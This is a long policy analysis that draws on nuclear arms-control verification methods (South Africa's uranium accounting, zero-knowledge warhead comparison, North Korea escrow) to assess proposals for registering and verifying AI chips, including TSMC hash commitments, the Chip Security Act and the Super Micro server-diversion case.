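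If the right-hand side of the balance is smaller than the left, someone may have removed HEU without declaring it, or the plant's measurements may be inaccurate. For 100,000 kilograms of depleted uranium, an error of 0.02 percentage points in the average uranium-235 content would shift the balance by 20 kilograms, enough for about 22 kilograms of HEU at 90% enrichment. South Africa's plant managers had measured the HEU to the standards of the time but paid less attention to the depleted uranium, which had little financial value. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports apparent discrepancies at both enrichment plants and suggests that the accounting system may have caused them.

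The team therefore compared the balance with transfers between plants, records of which equipment had been running, and electricity use since 1980. It also analysed uranium samples itself. The records came from the corporation that had made the uranium, so they were not strictly independent. But its staff had compiled them over fifteen years, largely to run the plant and manage its costs. A forger would have had to alter the records of production, breakdowns and electricity use so that they still agreed with one another and with the samples.

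The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years. According to PNNL's account, the IAEA could assess completeness only because the plants had kept fifteen years' worth. The corporation still withheld the shipping documents for uranium it had imported outside IAEA controls, because it wanted to protect the identity of its foreign suppliers. Some of this was natural uranium for the plant that made HEU, and the team could not use the documents to check the first term in its balance.

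In September 1992 the IAEA reported "no evidence" that South Africa had left any nuclear material out of its initial report. Its inspectors had also visited Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence of nuclear testing there. Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had built and then abandoned nuclear weapons. Inspectors learned that Vastrap had two shafts dug in the 1970s for underground tests. The earlier conclusions were still defensible, because the initial report had included the bombs' uranium and South Africa is not known to have tested a weapon at Vastrap, but the complete inventory had not shown what the material had been used for.

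By September 1993 the agency had carried out 22 inspection missions and examined many thousands of records. South African officials explained, among other things, how the HEU plant's unusual process gas had caused chemical losses, and the discrepancy there shrank substantially. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was "consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report". The agency gave no error margin in kilograms, and calling a declaration consistent is a weaker claim than calling it complete. The agency had not yet resolved the discrepancy at the second plant, which made low-enriched uranium for power stations.

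The history of the weapons was harder to check. Inspectors found that the numbers on surviving parts matched the logbooks. But South Africa had destroyed most of its classified documents by 23 March 1993, the day before the announcement, and had kept no record of dismantling the first device. The inspectors themselves advised destroying the remaining archive after three months, presumably because the records that could prove the declaration complete could also help someone else build a bomb.

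### Choosing a genuine reference warhead

A treaty to dismantle warheads would raise a different difficulty, because the inspector would have the warhead at hand but its owner would not let anyone look inside. The inspector could test for a few agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. But Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a cheat would then know exactly which substitutions would pass. They favour a template method, which compares each warhead with a reference warhead of the same type.

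If the reference warhead is a dummy, every dummy built like it will pass. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a critique from Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues note that all the items a country presents could match one another and still be equivalent to an empty container. A registry has the same weakness if a manufacturer controls the first reading of a chip's physical unclonable function (PUF).

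The usual remedy is to take the reference warhead from a missile on active duty. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site, where the inspector picks a warhead from a random missile. The host country relies on these missiles to deter an attack, so it has a strong reason to arm them with real warheads.

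If a fraction *f* of the deployed missiles carry dummies and the inspector picks *k* references at random from a large force, the chance that all of them are dummies is about *f*^*k*. With dummies on 10% of the missiles, a single reference has a 10% chance of being a dummy, but three have a 0.1% chance of all being dummies. If the inspector draws a mixture of real warheads and dummies, comparing them with one another will reveal it. To be fairly sure of supplying a false reference, the host would have to disarm most of its missiles.

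This reasoning works only for deployed warhead types, and future treaties may well cover stored weapons too. If a country keeps a type only in storage, inspectors have no deployed example to pick, so they would have to rely on the host's records or other evidence of where the reference came from.

They must also prevent anyone from swapping the reference after choosing it. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) describe both sides accompanying the warhead to a dismantling facility under tamper-proof seals. Workers take it apart under controls meant to stop anyone from carrying objects in or out, and the pit, a hollow sphere of plutonium, becomes the reference. This requires much more access than New START gave inspectors, who counted warheads on missiles but did not take any away.

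### The zero-knowledge protocol

In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston published a protocol in *Nature* that compares warheads without revealing their design. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. An earlier paper, Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, gives the steps:

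1. The inspector picks one or more reference warheads at random from deployment sites. These and the warheads to be checked go into sealed containers.
2. Both sides agree on a number, *N*max, that every detector should show at the end.
3. The host, who knows the design, works out how many counts each detector will gain from neutrons passing through a real warhead. It secretly preloads the detector with enough counts to bring the expected total to *N*max.
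4. The host offers the detectors in pairs with equal preloads. The inspector decides which detector in each pair to use on the reference and which to use on the warhead under test.
5. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds to the detectors' counts. If the objects match, every detector finishes near *N*max.

The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so there are no electronics to tamper with. Suppose *N*max is 1,000 and a real warhead adds 400 bubbles to one detector. The host preloads 600, so the inspector sees about 1,000 at the end and can't learn the 400 from that total. If a dummy adds 500 instead, the total is about 1,100. Random variation is around 32 bubbles, the square root of 1,000, so an excess of 100 would be suspicious.

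The host could try to hide the dummy by preloading its detector with only 500 bubbles. But if the inspector assigns that detector to the reference, the reference finishes at 900 and the dummy at 1,100, so the host has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, calculate the chance of detection after *n* rounds as 1 − (1/2)^*n*, or about 99.9% after ten. Repeating the test is unnecessary when there are many warheads. If 25 items include one dummy, and the inspector randomly assigns 26 preloaded images to the 25 items and the reference, the dummy has a 1 in 26 chance of getting the image made for it, so the host has a 96% chance of being caught.

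The check fails if the reference is also a dummy, because the host can then preload every detector with 500 and both objects will finish at 1,000 whichever detectors the inspector assigns to them. Assigning detectors at random shows that the objects are alike, but only the random choice of missile gives the inspector reason to think they are warheads.

According to Marleau and colleagues, the 2014 paper treats an authenticated reference as optional because comparing many objects with partly known histories would provide some confidence. Marleau's group saw no way to do without one. They also object that the reference warhead has to be present at every later inspection, so both sides must guard it until the inspections end. Storing a measurement of the warhead would be easier, but that measurement would itself be secret, and each side would have to trust how it was kept.

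A failed test also reveals something about a detector's secret preload, because the detector does not finish at *N*max. Marleau and colleagues think inspectors would want to see the system reject a known dummy before trusting it, but under this protocol that demonstration could expose part of the warhead's design.

### Experiments with stand-in warheads

Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations, using a model of a metal object made for calibrating imaging systems and a dummy version with lead rings in place of tungsten ones. With 60 to 65 detectors and a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of valid objects, their best statistical test missed fewer than 1% of the dummies. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) then demonstrated the technique with real detectors and confirmed that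 two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

However, fast neutrons interact with different isotopes in much the same way. Engel and Danagoulian note that the 2016 method might therefore miss a dummy made of the right element but the wrong isotopes, such as plutonium unsuitable for the original weapon. They instead used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. The host supplied an absorbing filter of unknown composition, which hid the object's own contribution to the measurement.

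The researchers' reference was a cylinder of 90% molybdenum and 10% tungsten, which stood in for two isotopes of plutonium. After about five minutes of measurement per object, the test rejected cylinders that were 50% and 90% tungsten. A rectangular block passed when the beam struck it head-on but failed when the researchers turned it by 45 or 90 degrees. They left open whether some other combination of elements could imitate plutonium or uranium.

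In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) used highly enriched uranium plates as the reference and depleted uranium plates as the dummy, and their measurements distinguished the two. The information barrier is a circuit of about 500 simple components, large enough for inspectors to X-ray, and it reports only counts from agreed time windows. But the researchers acknowledge that someone could substitute a component during manufacture or shipping. An inspector who cannot trust the reference warhead may have just as little reason to trust the measuring equipment, and the researchers leave the origin of both to treaty negotiators.

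In all these experiments, the researchers knew what the reference was because they had chosen or made it. They tested the comparison but not how two hostile countries would agree on the first warhead to use as a reference. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* calls that an open question, since a full answer would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

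### Using the same remedies for chips

Old production records are probably the easiest of these remedies to apply to a chip registry. A foundry already keeps test results, maintenance logs and purchase records for its own purposes. A regulator could require it to keep them for longer, because inspectors in South Africa needed records three times as old as the rules demanded. The foundry would have to let outsiders read commercially sensitive files. It might want to withhold its customers' names, as South Africa withheld its suppliers' names, but an inspector could need them.

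An inspector may need a genuine accelerator as a reference to compare with others, for example by power use or X-ray image. The inspector should choose it at random from those doing useful work in a data centre instead of accepting a sample from the manufacturer. A dummy could not do that work, just as a dummy warhead could not deter an attack. But a working accelerator might still contain a hidden circuit or a key that someone has copied. If the foundry altered every chip in the same way, the reference would match the rest and the comparison would not reveal the change. The data centre's owner would also have to accept visits at short notice and give up hardware that inspectors might keep under seal for years.

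Chip identifiers can reveal gaps in a registry, much as North Korea's waste samples implied undeclared plutonium, although chipmaking leaves no waste as distinctive. An ECID usually includes the lot and wafer, so if an investigator finds a genuine chip from a wafer that is not in the registry, the registry is incomplete. A single chip would not show whether the foundry had left out one wafer or a thousand. To find out, investigators would need to search the foundry's records and scrap, and perhaps undeclared warehouses or data centres, which is the kind of access North Korea refused the IAEA.

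## The proposal that TSMC seal its record of chips made

Inspectors could rely more on a list of AI chips if its keeper had fixed the contents before anyone had much reason to falsify them. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, therefore proposes that TSMC publish a hash commitment to its record of the chips it has made. The commitment is a short value computed from the whole record, which TSMC would keep secret. Anyone who later saw the record could recompute the value and check whether the record had changed.

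Cankaya wants the commitment partly to protect evidence of smuggling. In December 2025 US authorities shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 processors to China. An insider helping such a network might alter TSMC's database to hide missing chips. As evidence of the insider threat, Cankaya cites three people, including current and former TSMC employees, whom Taiwan detained in August 2025 for allegedly stealing secrets of a new manufacturing process. But investigators found photographs of screens, and photographing a screen takes much less access than editing a production database.

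Cankaya also has a future AI treaty in mind. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know how many AI chips exist before it trusted the other's list of data centres. A record from TSMC could provide that number without either country having to trust the other's chip companies. A commitment published before the stakes are high would be harder to dismiss, because after that either side may suspect that someone has put pressure on TSMC.

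### Who records a chip's number

The proposal assumes that TSMC has a list of every AI chip it has made and that each chip carries a unique number. Cankaya's title says TSMC "most definitely" has such a record, but the text says "in all likelihood". Cankaya bases this on the industry standard for ECIDs and on a foundry's need to trace defects, and quotes no confirmation from TSMC.

The standard does not ensure that a chip has an ECID, because designers choose whether to include one. Electronic Products & Technology describes a product that helps them do so. SC Magazine's *Detecting and Reducing Counterfeit Chips* called the practice "far from universal", though it had caught on for processors. NVIDIA uses such numbers in some products. Its driver code for Tegra processors names fuses for the factory, lot, wafer and coordinates. According to NVIDIA's *NvSys Structure Changes*, its Orin and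 Thor chips have a 512-bit ECID, which software receives in hashed form. None of these chips is a data-centre accelerator, but NVIDIA probably tracks its most expensive chips at least as carefully.

It is less clear who burns the identifying number into an accelerator. Cankaya says this happens during wafer test, while the die is still at the foundry. But Nenni, in *Ever wondered What Happens After Your Chip Leaves TSMC*, lists wafer test among the steps that follow TSMC's work. I-Connect007 reports that all the plants that do TSMC's advanced packaging are in Taiwan, and that a contractor, Amkor, will probably open one in Arizona in 2027 or 2028. A foundry that packages the dies itself probably has their test results, though another company may run the test.

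TSMC must at least know which wafers it has processed and how many dies each one holds. If the ECID encodes only the lot, wafer and position, TSMC could calculate every possible number even if it burned none of them into the chips itself. It might not know which dies went into working products. NVIDIA would know that, and its signing authority also certifies the public keys of its data-centre processors. A full record may therefore need data from both companies.

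Reading an ECID is easier than finding out who wrote it. C.J. Clark, who chaired the group that developed the standard, told IEEE-USA InSight that the tools needed to read one cost less than $250, though they would not work if the designer had blocked the test port.

### A Merkle tree with eight chips

If TSMC hashed its entire list as one file, it would have to reveal the whole file to prove that one chip was on it. Cankaya instead suggests a Merkle tree, which hashes each chip's entry separately and combines the hashes in pairs. Suppose a batch contains eight chips, and H is the hash function.

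1. TSMC hashes each chip's entry to get eight values, h₁ to h₈.
2. It hashes these in pairs, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and likewise for h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
3. It pairs the results, so that h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈).
4. It publishes the root, H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈).

Years later, an inspector finds chip 3 and asks whether it was on the list. TSMC supplies the chip's entry and three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The inspector hashes the entry to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈. If the result matches the published root, chip 3 was on the list when TSMC published it. If someone had since changed the entry, h₃ would be different, and so would every value calculated from it.

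Each doubling of the list adds only one hash to this inclusion proof. Ten million is between 2^23 (about 8.4 million) and 2^24 (about 16.8 million), so a proof for one chip among ten million needs up to 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. However, the length of the proof reveals the approximate size of the list, and Cankaya wants the number of chips in each batch to stay secret. TSMC could hide that number by adding empty entries before calculating the root.

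### Why each entry needs a random value

The inspector who receives h₄ in the proof for chip 3 learns the hash of another chip's entry. If the entry contains only an ECID, the inspector can search for the number, as with the Texas Instruments layout. The documentation for U-Boot, open-source software that starts up small computers, describes the 64-bit identifier on NVIDIA's Tegra chips. Its lot code has five characters, each a digit or a letter, which gives about 60 million possibilities. With 25 wafers in a lot and 60 dies on a wafer, a given product and factory would have about 91 billion possible numbers. A graphics card that computes ten billion hashes a second could try them all in about nine seconds.

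Chip 4 is probably next to chip 3 on the wafer, so the first few guesses might be enough. A competitor that collected many proofs could learn which dies were on the list and estimate TSMC's yield, a closely guarded figure.

To prevent this, TSMC can add a different secret random value *r* to each entry before hashing it:

leaf = H(identifier, *r*)

If *r* has 256 bits, nobody can test a guess without knowing *r*. TSMC reveals *r* only when it opens that entry for an inspector, and the hashes of neighbouring entries then reveal nothing about what those entries contain.

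TSMC would have to keep these random values for as long as the record mattered. If an insider deleted them, TSMC could no longer prove that any chip was on the list. Cankaya says that a commitment would secure the record against tampering even by states, but it would only let others detect a change. The published root cannot restore a destroyed record, so TSMC would also need encrypted copies in places that no single insider or government could reach.

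TSMC would also have to preserve the exact format of its records. A new database that stored dates differently would produce different hashes, and the mismatch would look the same as fraud. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) discusses this problem for other AI monitoring equipment and recommends that the parties agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

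### Adding new chips without rewriting the old list

TSMC makes chips every day, so its list would keep growing. Cankaya suggests publishing a new root with each batch and cites Certificate Transparency, a system that has logged more than 2.5 billion website certificates since 2013. A browser uses a website's certificate to check which public key belongs to the site. If a certificate authority issues one to an impostor, the impostor can pose as the site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the site's real owner can look for any they did not request.

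A log's operator has to show that it has only added certificates and has not changed old ones. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines a consistency proof for this. Suppose TSMC first publishes a root for four chips, h₁₂₃₄, and later a root for all eight. To show that the first four entries are unchanged, it supplies h₅₆₇₈. Anyone can hash h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈ and check that the result is the new root. For ten million entries, the proof needs at most 25 hashes.

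If TSMC were dishonest, it could still keep two lists and show the United States one root and China another, each with valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not solve this problem, and they say users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

Outside witnesses can make it much harder for TSMC to show different lists to different countries. A witness keeps the last root it signed. When TSMC presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new list extends the old one. If inspectors accept only roots signed by, say, an American, a Chinese and a Taiwanese witness, TSMC would need all three to sign both lists. Since TSMC might publish only a few roots a year, it could also print them in newspapers.

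Witnesses can confirm that a list has only grown, but not that its entries are true. Certificate Transparency leaves that check to the public, who can read the entries. A bank, for example, can spot a certificate it didn't request. Nobody outside TSMC could check its hidden entries this way. NVIDIA could ask for an inclusion proof for every chip it receives, which would show that TSMC had listed those chips, but wouldn't reveal any that TSMC made in secret for someone else.

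Certificate Transparency was also designed in the hope that browsers will eventually reject any certificate that is not in a log, which would force authorities to log every certificate. Honest data centres could likewise refuse chips without an inclusion proof. The owner of a secret data centre would have no reason to refuse them, and might well prefer unlisted chips.

### The escrow proposed for North Korea

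Arms control researchers worked out a similar scheme for a country that fears its declaration will become a list of targets. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explored ways to get states to commit early to their warhead numbers. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applied the idea to North Korea. The country would commit to a complete declaration of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations and reveal the sites one at a time as talks progressed.

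An ordinary Merkle tree can prove that an entry is on a list but not that it is missing. Philippe and colleagues solve this by laying a grid over a map of North Korea, with points about a mile apart, and giving each of the 151,200 points its own leaf in the tree. They expect only 100 to 200 leaves to describe sites. The rest contain a commitment to an empty entry. If the United States suspects a site, it sends the coordinates, and North Korea opens that leaf to show whether it declared anything there, without revealing anything about other places.

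TSMC could do the same with wafers. Each possible die position would have its own leaf, marked as a good die, a reject or an empty position. For 10,000 wafers with 60 positions each, the tree would have 600,000 leaves, and a proof would take 20 hashes. If a die marked as a scrapped reject turned up in a working server, the entry would be evidence of a false report. With a list of only good chips, TSMC could say it had left the chip out by mistake. The tree would not expose a wafer that TSMC had never listed.

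Each entry in the escrow also has several layers that can be revealed separately. North Korea could first reveal that a site stores weapons and only later how many. Similarly, TSMC could prove that a chip existed and what model it was without naming the customer. It would still have committed to the customer's name, which an inspector with clearance could see if a dispute arose.

Philippe and colleagues add a random number from the inspectors to each entry. North Korea cannot know this number in advance, so a commitment that includes it can't be older than the number. Publishing the commitment proves that it existed by the publication date. TSMC needs only this second proof, since its record just has to have existed before a dispute.

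The commitment must also remain secure as codebreaking advances. Researchers have found two documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function. A record keeper that could do this with its own hash function could prepare two lists with the same root and choose later which to reveal. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the commitment remains secure as long as one of them does. Each country could then choose one it trusts.

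Other proposals add ways to check a hidden declaration. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests that a state commit to a declaration of its missile silos, use a public source of random numbers to pick some of them, and show by satellite that those silos are empty. Perry and Zhukov's *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to show that hidden warhead records comply with a treaty's limits. TSMC could similarly use a public random number to choose which wafers an auditor compares with test logs and deliveries. It would have to publish the root before the number was drawn, so that it couldn't alter the chosen entries.

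But the escrow alone cannot show that a declaration is complete. Philippe and colleagues propose sending inspectors to any suspected site that North Korea leaves out. The IAEA asked for that kind of access in 1993, and North Korea refused. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure would encourage an honest declaration, but that argument is reasonable only if the country expects inspectors to get in.

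### False and missing entries from the start

A commitment fixes whatever TSMC recorded, whether or not it was true. In the example of the five accelerators, it would expose the employee who replaced chip D's details with chip H's, if TSMC had published the root before the swap. It would not expose accelerator G, which nobody enrolled, or an entry that described a dummy from the beginning. If TSMC had underreported its good dies, the commitment would preserve the false total.

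A list of chip numbers would also do less against smuggling than Cankaya suggests. An insider who wanted to hide a diversion would probably falsify the customer or shipment details, and the commitment would reveal this only if each entry included those details. The network that US authorities broke up in December 2025 used shell companies and false shipping documents, so TSMC's records could have been accurate. Cankaya accepts that finding out where the chips went is harder, and that it calls for a registry that tracks them after sale.

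The commitment would cover only TSMC's own chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the company's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at more than 90% as of 2023, so its record would be a good start. However, NVIDIA also uses Samsung, and a country that wanted secret computing power could buy from a domestic foundry. That foundry would have to publish a commitment too, and its government would be the one most likely to want chips left out of the record.

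**Copied numbers.** If another chip reports a listed ECID, the inclusion proof is equally valid for that chip. Cankaya's defence of ECIDs covers only changes to a finished die. Cankaya argues that even skilled opening and repackaging should leave traces of acid that a laboratory could detect, but knows of no published work that demonstrates this for tampered chips. A new chip with blank fuses, or a cheap controller, could return the copied number without having any such traces.

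If each entry included the chip's public key, an inspector could expose such copies by asking for a signature, unless the cheat also had the private key. NVIDIA would have to give TSMC the public keys or publish a commitment of its own, and both companies would have to link each key to the right die.

### How likely is secret production?

Cankaya calls the possibility that the first record is already fraudulent "somewhat contrived", because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments really wanted them, and a government would have had to pressure TSMC without outsiders or whistleblowers noticing.

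This is a fairly good reply for chips that TSMC has already made. Some buyers have had a motive for secrecy since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China, but the best-known case suggests that they had easier methods than unrecorded production. The dies that reportedly reached Huawei through Sophgo came from ordinary orders, which TSMC could record as usual. A buyer with a convincing order form could use a false customer name without the accomplices inside the foundry that an unlisted chip would have required.

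The same case weakens the claim that TSMC can still act before a dispute. TSMC has faced a possible penalty over those orders, so it already has a reason to care what its records for 2023 and 2024 show. A commitment published now would prove that nobody changed the records after publication, but it would not rule out changes made between the discovery in October 2024 and publication. Records of undisputed orders would be more convincing.

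Cankaya's reply doesn't cover small-scale fraud, which can happen without a government's involvement. A foundry employee could sell good dies as scrap for personal profit, and those dies could be missing from the record before TSMC seals it. The number of missing dies might matter to a smuggler even if it is too small to matter for a treaty.

The larger gap is that an early commitment doesn't cover chips TSMC makes later, so each new batch needs its own honest record. By the time the United States and China had a treaty, much of the computing power it covered might come from chips made after the first commitment, when governments would have a strong reason to want some left off the record. If TSMC left 1% of the next ten million chips off its list, 100,000 would be missing, but all its consistency proofs would still be valid.

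Cankaya's later working paper makes less generous assumptions about the parties. Its worst case is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and it does not rely on seals, fingerprints or signing keys as the only layer of defence. It assumes that a cheat wants to avoid discovery, so even a modest chance of being caught may deter cheating if the penalty is high enough. On that reasoning, TSMC would be deterred only if it expected outsiders to check each new batch against evidence it did not control, such as the memory makers' sales records or chips that inspectors found in use.

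## Registries of AI chips after sale and the dummy-server case

Even a complete and accurate list from TSMC would not show where its chips went after the first sale. Buyers can move, resell or scrap chips far from the companies that helped make them. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with diverting AI servers to China and setting out dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

Two of the men worked for Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers with NVIDIA's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office. The third, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

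The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers in its own name, and that the defendants and the company's executives prepared false documents to make it appear that the company would use the servers itself. After the servers arrived, the company allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

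The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department gives a value for the diverted servers only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China, but news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods.

In August 2025 Super Micro audited the servers the company was supposedly storing. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas for such inspections. Some of the replicas reappeared for a planned visit by the US Department of Commerce, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer before the visit to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

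Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (The Indian Express) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His plea does not prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

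### Why correct manufacturing records did not help

The alleged lies were about who would use the servers and what was in the warehouse. Nobody has alleged that Super Micro or NVIDIA recorded the wrong serial numbers when they made the hardware. An inspector with a perfect list could have found an object with the right number for every entry, because someone had moved the stickers that carried the numbers.

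A server's sticker identifies only the case. Each accelerator inside has its own ECID, and NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips also have a private key. A replica that doesn't work can't return an ECID or sign a random number, so the alleged trick could fool only people who didn't turn the servers on. These dummies needed only stickers attached to them, whereas the dummy in the earlier example of five accelerators needed a false key in the registry.

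An inspector could pick servers at random, have them opened and switched on, and request a signature from each accelerator. If nearly every server is a dummy, testing one is probably enough. If one in ten is a dummy, testing 20 gives about an 88% chance of finding at least one. A warehouse may not have enough power for a full test, but the inspector could seal a few servers and take them to a data centre for it.

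A better dummy could contain a small computer that forwards the inspector's random number over the internet to the real server in China and returns a genuine signature. Fetter and Garwin feared the same kind of relay with missile tags. The inspector can defeat the relay by cutting the dummy's network connections, including any hidden radio link, or by giving the device a heavy workload.

Smugglers can also put a false label on a real chip. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that a New York man is accused of hiring workers to replace NVIDIA's labels with labels for a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. A customs officer who searched a list of NVIDIA products for that brand would find nothing,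 but reading the ECID would identify the chip.

### Who would keep the record

Proposals to register AI chips predate the Super Micro case. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a directory of chip owners, who would report transfers so that inspectors could find the chips and check what they had been used for. The 2025 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees added tamper-resistant enclosures and factory inspections. Both proposals were written with international agreements in mind, but the scheme closest to becoming law is a US export control.

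The Chip Security Act would require exporters of AI chips to use a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted the chips. Representative Bill Huizenga filed a version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user. NVIDIA's own system, Fleet Intelligence, runs on customers' servers.

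| | Chip Security Act, June 2026 amendment | NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | Designers, makers, sellers and others, if Commerce asks | Software on the customer's servers |
| What the record contains | Location and current end-user | Chip identity, location and operating data |
| Who holds it | Commerce | NVIDIA, with customers able to use it in government checks |
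| Chips already sold | New duties apply when someone exports or transfers them | Customers can install the software on H100s and later chips |

The amendment leaves Commerce to choose among several mechanisms, including a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site. Another is a regular statement by an American-owned or otherwise reliable company that it still has all its chips, if Commerce is satisfied that the company controls their operation, repair and disposal.

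A third mechanism measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted "landmark" server. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. However, the test locates whatever holds the private key, so if someone copied the key at the factory, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer for an accelerator in China.

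The first mechanism has a more obvious weakness. Super Micro's audit in August 2025 was an inventory at the customer's storage site, the same kind of check that the defendants allegedly prepared their dummy servers for. The amendment calls for "reliable verification", so Commerce could require auditors to test the chips, but the text does not define an audit that way.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises an earlier committee version of the bill for calling for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because a company that knows the date of an audit has time to move stickers. Under New START, inspectors named the site only hours before they arrived. Commerce could still require surprise visits in its regulations.

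Rehman also objects that the record of locations and end-users is optional, and the June amendment kept it optional. The committee version said that the final rule must require reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but the amendment says only that it "may". Without such reports, a chip could stop responding without anyone outside the company knowing.

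By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. A House committee had approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times reported in November that the Senate's version of the defence bill included it (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed then agreed to include it in the final package, which Congress still had to pass. The final wording may differ from Huizenga's version.

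The registry would be incomplete because nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. The smuggling network that US authorities broke up in December 2025 bought its chips from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News, and hid what it was exporting. A registry of declared exports would have had no entries for those chips. If NVIDIA's sales records also covered domestic chips, an investigator who found one in Hong Kong could at least trace it to its first buyer.

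### Does any industry scheme tie a chip to a place?

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. An open-source program on each server reads operating data and sends it to a cloud service run by NVIDIA (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the system also uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that components are genuine. It supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without that check.

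By then the system covered more than 100,000 processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and NVIDIA also planned to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Together, these measures could tie a chip's identity to a place that someone had visited, but only if inspectors collected signatures from the chips in the room and compared them with the identities the software had reported from that address. NVIDIA has not said whether its inspectors will do this or how the system will check locations. If inspectors only count servers, they could miss that the software is reporting from somewhere else, because nobody would have compared the two records.

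The software also depends on the owner's cooperation. A smuggler would not install it on a diverted server, and an owner can explain missing data by claiming that a server is in storage. Missing reports are still useful. If customers had to activate servers within, for example, 60 days of delivery or accept a visit, thousands of servers that never came online would have drawn attention. AI hardware loses value quickly, so few honest buyers would want to store it for long.

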